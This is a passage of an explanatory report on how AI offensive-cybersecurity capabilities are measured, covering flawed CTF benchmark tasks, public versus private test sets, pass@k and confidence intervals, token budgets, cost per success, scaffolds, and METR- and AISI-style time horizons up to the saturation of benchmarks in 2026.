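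Some faulty tasks still get into published benchmarks. The American testers fixed bugs in several Cybench challenges before they used it in 2024. InterCode's CTF set had more serious problems. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) left out some tasks as unsolvable, and *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excluded ten as erroneous. If ten of 100 tasks are broken, a model that solves every working task scores 90%, and a reader may conclude that it still has room to improve. Teams that remove different tasks also report results from different tests under the same name.

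OSS-Fuzz had already triggered every flaw in CyberGym, which is strong evidence that the flaws can be reproduced. The builders reran its saved inputs on the vulnerable and fixed versions of each program and dropped the cases that no longer worked. A task may still be poor if its description is too vague. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced the descriptions by rephrasing the notes that developers wrote when they fixed the flaws. It also screened out notes that gave too little information or covered several fixes at once. People checked 300 of its decisions and found a precision of 96%. If that rate holds for the whole benchmark, around 60 of the 1,507 tasks have inadequate descriptions.

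The price of starting from proven flaws is that all of them are old ones, with public fixes.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Most of the errors described above came to light because the benchmarks were public. Outside teams ran InterCode and Cybench and reported the problems they found. Public tasks also let anyone test a new model without asking permission, and they let rival developers compare their models on the same tasks. Anthropic and the makers of the Chinese models Kimi and GLM, for example, have all reported CyberGym results. Zhang and colleagues made this argument for Cybench in 2024, noting that AISI and OpenAI were using CTF challenges that nobody else could run.

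The main drawback of using public tasks is that they can end up in a model's training data, sometimes because a developer put them there on purpose. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes CTF-Dojo, a project that automatically packaged 658 public challenges and trained agents on 486 successful attempts.

A second worry is misuse. Zhang and colleagues considered that attackers might benefit from their agent and tasks, but decided to publish. They argued that similar tools were already available, that governments needed evidence, and that agents at the time couldn't complete difficult tasks. The last argument no longer holds. The others hold up better, at least for the tasks. The contest organisers had already released the challenges with detailed solutions, so keeping Cybench secret would have protected very little.

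An organisation that writes its own tasks can keep them private. AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, to prevent misuse. Irregular publishes the method behind CyScenarioBench but not the tasks, so that models can't learn them. No model should have seen such tasks before the test, which is especially important if the result will influence whether a developer releases a model. But outsiders can't check whether an "expert-level" task deserves its rating or whether a task is broken. After running the full set of tasks in the 2024 joint test, AISI found a small number of severe errors in its own set-up that outsiders could not have noticed. It corrected them and said so in the report.

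AISI used the same exercise to compare public and private challenges. Models did slightly worse on the private ones, as would be expected if they had already seen some of the public ones. AISI considered the comparison highly uncertain because there were few tasks, the two sets differed in content, and the people who rated difficulty knew which tasks were public.

A builder can also publish some of a benchmark's tasks and keep the rest private. Anurin and colleagues published 11 of the 3CB challenges and held back four. If a model does much better on the published ones, it has probably seen them. But with only four private challenges, each one changes the private score by 25 percentage points, so the check would catch only large differences. A larger private set would work better, and it would have to come from the same design process as the public tasks for the comparison to mean much. Governments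 with their own private benchmarks can get a similar effect by using them alongside public ones. AISI and CAISI used a small set of public and private benchmarks for their preliminary results on Kimi K3, so other testers can repeat only the ExploitBench part.

Another defence is to use fresh material, which is easier to get from past flaws than from hand-written tasks. OSS-Fuzz keeps finding vulnerabilities, so a builder can keep adding ones that developers fixed after a model's training ended. Wang and colleagues included 139 recent flaws partly for this reason, and they saw no strong effect of earlier exposure when they compared results. The newest flaw in their set dates from April 2025, so they would need to collect a new batch for the models of late 2026.

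## How do repeated attempts become a score?

A language model's output is partly random, so testers run each task several times and summarise the results. The same ten attempts can give a score of 30% or 92%, depending on how testers summarise them.

### Success rate and pass@k

Suppose a model attempts a CTF task ten times, at $10 per attempt, and captures the flag three times. Its success rate is 30%, which estimates the chance that a single attempt will succeed.

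Someone who can keep trying needs a different number, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) traces its use to HumanEval, OpenAI's set of programming problems. For a model that succeeds c times in n attempts, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@5 is the chance that five of the ten recorded attempts, drawn at random, include at least one success. There are C(10, 5) = 252 possible draws. Seven attempts failed, so C(7, 5) = 21 of the draws contain only failures. The chance of such a draw is 21/252, or about 8%, so pass@5 is about 92%. With k = 1, the formula gives the ordinary success rate.

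Treating 30% as the true rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%, produces an estimate that is too low on average. The 30% is itself an estimate, and the errors in it don't cancel out when the calculation raises 0.7 to the fifth power. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates this bias in simulations.

A further measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts the two. An agent can have a high pass@k and still be unreliable, as the invented task shows:

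| Number | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, or pass@1 | 30% | How often does one attempt succeed? |
| pass@5 | about 92% | How likely is at least one success in five attempts? |
| pass^2 | about 7% | How likely are two attempts to succeed both times? |
| 95% interval for the success rate | about 11% to 60% | Which true success rates are compatible with these ten attempts? |
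| Cost per success | about $33 | What does a success cost on average, with the failures included? |

Published pass@k scores use different values of k. According to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's professional-level CTF tasks and 93.1% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. The first figure is pass@12 and the second is pass@1, so they measure different things. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 100% on Cybench at pass@30, while Claude Mythos Preview reached 100% at pass@1. A model that succeeds on only one attempt in ten would have a pass@30 of about 96%, so Opus 4.6 could have reached its score while failing often, but Mythos Preview could not.

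### How much of a score is luck?

A success rate measured over ten attempts can differ substantially from the model's true rate by chance. The interval in the table comes from the Wilson method, which suits small samples better than the textbook formula. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the success rate would still be 30%, but the interval would shrink to between 22% and 40%.

The uncertainty carries over to pass@k. If the true success rate were 11%, five attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time, and if it were 60%, about 99% of the time. The 92% is therefore much less certain than it looks. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper about a different type of language model, recommends making at least two to four times as many attempts as k, so ten attempts is the bare minimum for pass@5.

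A score of zero needs the same caution. If a model fails all ten attempts, the Wilson interval still extends to 28%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that success rates on difficult tasks can be extremely small. A model that succeeds 1.7% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 84% of tests, and the tester would probably conclude that the model can't do the task.

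To score a whole benchmark, testers calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) sets out. They can't pool all the attempts first, because the score depends on how successes are spread across tasks. For example, a model that always solves one of two tasks and never the other has the same 50% success rate as a model that solves each task half the time. With five attempts per task, the first model solves only one task, while the second has about a 97% chance of solving each.

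Benchmark scores also depend on which tasks the builder included, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce that uncertainty. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) estimated this uncertainty by recalculating scores on randomly redrawn sets of Cybench tasks, using 39 tasks with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 solved 94%, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86%, with an interval of 77% to 95%.

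GPT-5.5's lead is probably real, even though the two models' intervals overlap. Both models faced the same tasks, so a hard selection of tasks would lower both scores. When Kassianik and colleagues compared the models task by task, GPT-5.5 led by 7.7 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 15.4, so the size of the lead is very uncertain.

### Credit for getting partway

If every model fails every attempt, pass@k is zero for all of them and the tester can't tell them apart. Cybench's subtasks were one way to address this, but they guide the agent through a fixed sequence of steps. Testers can avoid that by letting the agent work without subtasks and scoring its progress from the log afterwards.

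Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, did this for ten challenges. They used solutions that players had posted online to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as gaining a first foothold on the target. Agents earned credit for reaching a checkpoint by any method. In preliminary tests, no model captured the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so a yes-or-no score would have been zero for every model. With partial credit, the ten models scored from 5% to 35% of the checkpoints, averaged over three attempts per challenge. The models were relatively cheap and mostly from 2025, and each attempt stopped after 60 steps. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, but the method is still useful.

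Human markers at first needed several hours to mark one log, and still needed up to an hour once they knew the challenge. Al-Kaswan and colleagues automated the marking by using one language model to summarise each log and another to judge the summary against the checkpoints. They compared the results with human marks on 60 logs using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pairs of human markers averaged 0.78. The best pair of models reached 0.72 against the humans, but one of the three summarising models gave negative values with every judge. Without a check of this kind, it is hard to trust a partial-credit score from an automated marker.

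A correctly marked score of 35% means only that the model reached 35% of the checkpoints, not that it has a 35% chance of capturing the flag or has done 35% of the work. Every checkpoint counts the same, however hard it is to reach, and the agents tended to make their progress early and then get lost. The checkpoints also come from published solutions, so a model that finds an unpublished route may get too little credit. Shukla, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proposed another partial score, the CTF Competency Index, which is even more likely to undervalue an unusual solution because it measures how closely an agent's solution matches one written by a human expert.

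### What a larger budget reveals

A tester also has to decide how many tokens to allow before stopping an attempt. Until late 2025, allowing more did little to raise cyber scores, because models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that more tokens did raise the newest models' scores.

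Each organisation ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the agent's cycle. A model can't process 50 million tokens at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the history of an attempt to fit the model's input limit. Irregular used a similar technique.

Larger token budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

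AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens and about 40% with 200 million.

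A single long attempt is still affordable, but repeated attempts add up. AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,500 for one model.

AISI and Irregular acknowledge several limits to these findings:

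- They tested only cyber tasks, and results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggest that some software engineering tasks may not show the same continued gains.
- They couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffolds, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget.
- They made enough attempts to show that budgets matter but too few to measure success rates precisely, so the curves might shift with more data.

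A larger analysis, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding. It covered ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, with five attempts at each and the same limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit, though a gain of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens was enough to count as improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that a score taken while performance is still rising with more tokens is only a lower bound. The same applies to AISI's time horizons, which it long measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

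McFadyen and colleagues also separated three kinds of progress that an average success rate combines. A newer model may solve tasks that earlier ones couldn't, solve the same tasks more consistently, or solve them with fewer tokens. On the CTF tasks, newer models improved in all three ways. Across the benchmarks AISI studied, however, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

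A tester can use a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or divide them among several short ones. Dividing them helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. Ten attempts normally use far more tokens than one, so part of the gain in pass@k may come from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same total number of tokens, though they tested models on TerminalBench, a set of practical command-line tasks, and not on the security tasks. Ten short attempts succeeded at least once on 72% of tasks, against 66% for one long attempt. The advantage shrank in newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt.

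The rules for submitting answers also affect scores. Allowing repeated submissions within an attempt raised scores by 6 to 17 points on the five benchmarks outside security. In AISI's CTF runs, the model was told whether it had succeeded. That is reasonable for a task with a checkable result, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with those from a test that allows a single guess.

### Cost per success

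Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a low success rate can be falsely reassuring when attempts are cheap. It proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In one of its cryptography challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each, so each success cost about $224 on average. In a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts, but each success cost $965 on average. Attempts there cost about ten times as much, partly because Irregular allowed ten times as many steps.

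Failed attempts account for most of the cost because they may run to the limit, while a successful attempt stops when the model reaches its goal. In the cryptography challenge, a successful attempt cost only $2.87.

The $224 is an average, and the cost to any one attacker would vary widely. If attempts are independent, half of attackers would succeed for about $155 or less, but one in ten would spend more than $500.

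Irregular limits its argument to attackers who can try many targets, or the same target many times, and lose little by failing. For an attacker with one well-guarded target, whose first failure may alert the defenders, the chance of success within the first few attempts matters more than the price. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* adds that the figure omits other expenses, such as developing the agent and paying the people who work with it. Prices also fall, so a dollar figure soon goes out of date unless the tester also reports tokens. If a model never succeeds, the figure cannot be calculated, and the tester should state how much it spent before giving up, because failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit than failure after spending $2.

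Testers can also use cost per success to choose a budget. When AISI and Irregular plotted it against the token limit on each attempt, the cost was high at very low limits because few attempts succeeded. It fell as higher limits made successes more common, then rose again beyond some point because the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong.

The spending limit at the bottom of the dip gives the lowest cost per success, but it may not show the best the model can do. In the experiment by Kassianik and colleagues, raising the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the success rate by ten points, though each success became more expensive. A tester who wants to argue that a model lacks an ability needs to test it with limits above the dip.

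Some of their results on Cybench, with cost per success calculated from their totals, were:

| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate | Refused attempts | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $1.06 |
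| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.14 |

Kassianik and colleagues report costs about three times higher because they divide the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the number of tasks solved in an average round. Irregular's measure is different, so anyone comparing costs between studies has to check what each cost was divided by.

The $0.80 result comes from replaying the logs of the $2.10 attempts and counting a success only if it came before spending passed $0.80. The agents weren't told their budget, so the limit should not have affected how they paced their work. The same method shows that some models gain much more than others from a higher limit. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points between $0.80 and the full budget, whereas GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 because it had usually finished by the time it had spent $0.80.

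GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success in the table and by far the worst success rate. It refused about nine attempts in ten, and a refusal costs almost nothing. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures, so the 9.4% score reflects what a user with that account would have got from the model rather than what it could do. After OpenAI verified their account, they reran the test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2%. They caution that other conditions may have changed between the two runs. Even so, a reader who saw only the first score could have badly underestimated the model.

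### Tools and scaffolds

The tools in the test environment can also change a score. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, published in April 2026, tested ten models on all 200 NYU CTF Bench tasks. It compared Ubuntu, a general-purpose Linux system, with a version of Kali Linux that had more than 100 security tools preinstalled. Kali raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points. The difference between the two best models was smaller, with Claude Opus 4.5 solving 59% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 52%.

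In the well-equipped environment, automatically written instructions and tips for each category of task often lowered scores. Having one model plan and another execute brought no meaningful benefit.

Results for whole scaffolds can contradict each other. D-CIPHER divides a task among several agents, while EnIGMA gives a single agent interactive tools such as a debugger, which is used to examine programs as they run. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares their published results on NYU CTF Bench, 19.0% for D-CIPHER and 13.5% for EnIGMA. It calls the figures directly comparable and attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's division of labour.

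*CTFusion* (2026) ran both scaffolds with the same three models and found the reverse of their published order. EnIGMA beat D-CIPHER by 5.0 points with GPT-4.1, 4.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest lead is about three tasks and could easily be chance. But EnIGMA led with all three models, so it is hard to attribute D-CIPHER's higher published score to its design alone. Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if the models, limits or number of attempts differ.

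*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested how the choice of scaffold affects accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of general research and reasoning questions. The choice changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points, and on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model in the test gained the most from a structured scaffold. These results went against Starace's prediction, made before the experiment, that scaffolds would matter less as models improve. GAIA isn't a security test, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the effect to disappear with better models.

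A score therefore reflects the model, scaffold and budget together, and changing any one of them can affect it as much as the difference between two leading models. Many publications leave out details that readers need to account for this. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks in their study and found that 69% omitted the token budget and 56% omitted the number of attempts per task. AISI reported both in a 2026 comparison of closed models with open ones, which anyone can download and run. The caption lists 70 narrow tasks, five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

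## How long a task can a model complete, and how is that measured?

A success rate means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks, since a model that solves 60% of an easy suite may be weaker than one that solves 30% of a hard suite. A time horizon is easier to interpret because it expresses difficulty as the time a human expert needs. It is the length of task, measured this way, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The model itself may take much less time.

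METR developed the measure for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It wanted a scale that could cover both very weak and very strong models, because individual benchmarks were becoming too easy ever more quickly. The paper estimates a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). AISI has since applied the idea to its narrow cyber suite.

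### From attempts to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues calculate a horizon in four steps:

1. They give each task a human time. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, and the researchers take the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the task counts as 60 minutes and not 75. Where no human timing exists, the researchers estimate one.
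2. They run each model about eight times on each task and record every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. They fit a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale every doubling counts the same, so the step from 5 to 10 minutes is as large as the step from 5 to 10 hours.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, or through 80%.

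The curve is logistic, which means that it has a flattened S shape:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. Each model's h and β are the values that best match its recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

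With a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% chance of success when 60 / (60 + t) = 0.8, which gives t = 15, so its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. It would succeed on a four-hour task 20% of the time, and its 95% horizon would be about three minutes.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widens as the slope gets gentler. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, so with a slope of 0.5, a 50% horizon of 60 minutes corresponds to an 80% horizon of less than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Readers can therefore misjudge a horizon by a factor of four or more if it is reported without its success rate.

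### AISI's estimates for cyber tasks

For its May 2026 study, AISI combined the measured and estimated expert times for its narrow suite with models' results on the same tasks. The models used a simple scaffold, under AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI focused on the horizon at 80% reliability, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means AISI estimated that the model, in this set-up, would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite.

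AISI fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time, which assumes that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared.

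A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That is about 2.8 times a year for a doubling time of 8 months, and about 5.9 times for 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes after one year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years it would be about two hours at the slower rate and nine hours at the faster one, so the revision makes a large difference to anyone planning defences.

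AISI fitted the trend to only a few models, and the earlier estimates used even fewer. When AISI recalculated the 4.7-month figure leaving out one model at a time, the results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single model produced the trend. It does not show how much the estimate may change when new models are added, and the revision from 8 months to 4.7 was much larger than the range in this check.

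Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, partly because the suite was no longer hard enough to measure the two models properly.

### Why the measure broke down at the top

Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The results gave almost no information about where either model would begin to fail, so the upper ends of the error bars on their estimated horizons became very large.

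Suppose, for example, that all six tasks take 12 hours and that the slope is 1. A model that can solve 90% of 12-hour tasks then has an 80% horizon of 27 hours, while one that can solve 99% has an 80% horizon of 297 hours. The weaker model would still solve all six tasks about half the time, so a perfect score can't distinguish between the two models, even though their horizons differ by a factor of eleven.

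METR had more long tasks and ran into the same problem. It expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the best models of early 2026 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes another METR researcher, David Rein, as saying that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

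With so few failures to fit, statistical choices affect the estimated time horizon more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. By contrast, a program can check every answer to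 AISI's narrow tasks, so a horizon measured on them may greatly overstate how long a model can work on a problem that has no clear test of success.

AISI deals with the shortage of hard tasks differently, by capping models at 2.5 million tokens. It says that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The cap causes enough failures to fit a curve, but the horizons then describe models working under a tight token limit that attackers don't have to follow.

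In July 2026, AISI estimated the effect of the token cap. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the lower cap, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one.

The cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 CTF tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tasks that take a person ten times as long typically needed five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

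The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. It exceeds the 12-hour maximum that AISI gave for its suite in May, so unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, it got the figure by extending the curve past its longest task. AISI's blog listed no newer doubling time in late November.

### Do other estimates agree?

AISI compared its cyber trend with METR's software results. Using METR's data for models from OpenAI's o1-preview onward, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Kwa and colleagues had found a much longer doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025, but had noted that growth might have accelerated since 2024.

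At least two other estimates exist for offensive security. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert anywhere from half a second to 25 hours. Peters estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months and stood at 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Peters called the work a rough research note. Each model had only one attempt at each task, and all the data on longer tasks came from CTF competitions.

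A larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

| Estimate | Skill and period | Reliability | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
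| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters | Cyber, models of about five years to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | about 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Kwa and colleagues | Software, 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 207 days | 3.4 times |
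| METR's data, as AISI analysed them | Software, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The doubling-time estimates that start in 2024 are fairly close together, between 4.2 and 5.7 months, but across that range, yearly growth in task length still varies from about fourfold to sevenfold.

The horizons themselves agree much less. Lyptus Research found that the best models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about three hours with two million tokens, thirty times what Peters had found less than a year earlier. Growth at either study's doubling time would explain only a small part of that difference, so the rest must come from differences in the tasks, the human timings and the set-up. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A single model's horizon also varies with the kind of work. Opus 4.6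 had a horizon of about 3 hours on Lyptus Research's cyber tasks and about 12 hours on METR's software tasks.

All of these studies use METR's method, so a flaw in it could affect every row of the table. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, provides a check because its measure is not based on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and plotted it against time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The jump AISI saw in Mythos Preview is therefore unlikely to result from how AISI timed its experts.

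### Is human time a good guide to difficulty?

The main objection to time horizons is that the time a person needs for a task may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. For example, a model can read thousands of lines of code in moments but fail at something a person would find obvious. AISI accepts that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

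Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the objection on METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 models. The usual method assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian instead fitted a curve to the models' results. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

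Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes lies within that flat stretch. If AISI's tasks have a similar one, some of the growth that AISI measured among earlier models required little improvement in ability, so the doubling time overstates their progress. But Fithian's result comes from METR's tasks, and cyber tasks could have a flat stretch elsewhere or none at all.

Even if experts agree exactly on how long a task takes, their time could be useless for predicting whether a model will solve it. AISI answers doubts about human timings by saying they are more objective than the alternatives, but that doesn't address this problem. Timings are more objective than points and skill levels, which depend on somebody's judgement. They also have an advantage over difficulty ratings calculated from models' scores, because those ratings can change with the choice of models.

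Human time is a defensible measure of task difficulty mainly because it predicts model performance, at least on average. In the METR study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. AISI's finding that longer tasks need more tokens also supports this, although individual tasks vary widely around the trend. Human time therefore seems good enough for comparing models across a large suite but unreliable for predicting the result on any one task. There are only six tasks at the top of AISI's suite, so a few that happen to suit models could distort the estimate.

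The timings also depend on whom the tester chooses. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from a live contest in which 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge, and calculated a horizon relative to the top 1% of teams. The same model has a shorter horizon when compared with faster people. Peters had relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate human times, and in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) announced plans to pay a security expert for better estimates.

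Another bias comes from counting only successful human attempts. In METR's original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because many of those who failed would have needed more time. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

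Errors like these affect the horizon much more than the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon will be too, but the horizons still double at the same rate. In the reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried.

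The doubling time is less reliable if the error in the human times varies with task length. Suppose the human times are right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for eight-hour tasks. Models whose horizon seems to rise from one hour to eight (three doublings) have then only gone from one hour to four (two doublings), so an apparent doubling time of 4.7 months would really be about 7 months. The error could also make progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger participants had worked on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. AISI's estimates could be wrong in either direction, because it has timed only a few people on its six longest tasks.

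## What have the scores shown, and why do benchmarks stop being useful?

AISI could not calculate a reliable time horizon for Mythos Preview because the model solved nearly everything in the suite. Ordinary success rates reached the same limit as the best models went from failing most tasks on several well-known narrow benchmarks in mid-2025 to solving most or all of them by the spring of 2026.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | What counts |
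|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10% (2024) | 100% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Single attempts |
| OpenAI's professional-level CTF tasks | 27% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 96% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| AISI's expert-level tasks | None solved before April 2025 | 73% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Average of five attempts |
| CyberGym | About 20% (2025) | 83% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Single attempts |

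### The record up to spring 2026

Cybench scores rose slowly at first from 10% in the original 2024 tests, then quickly. Irregular notes that most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, while the top score reached 82% by November 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved every task it was given on all ten attempts, although infrastructure limits meant that Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks.

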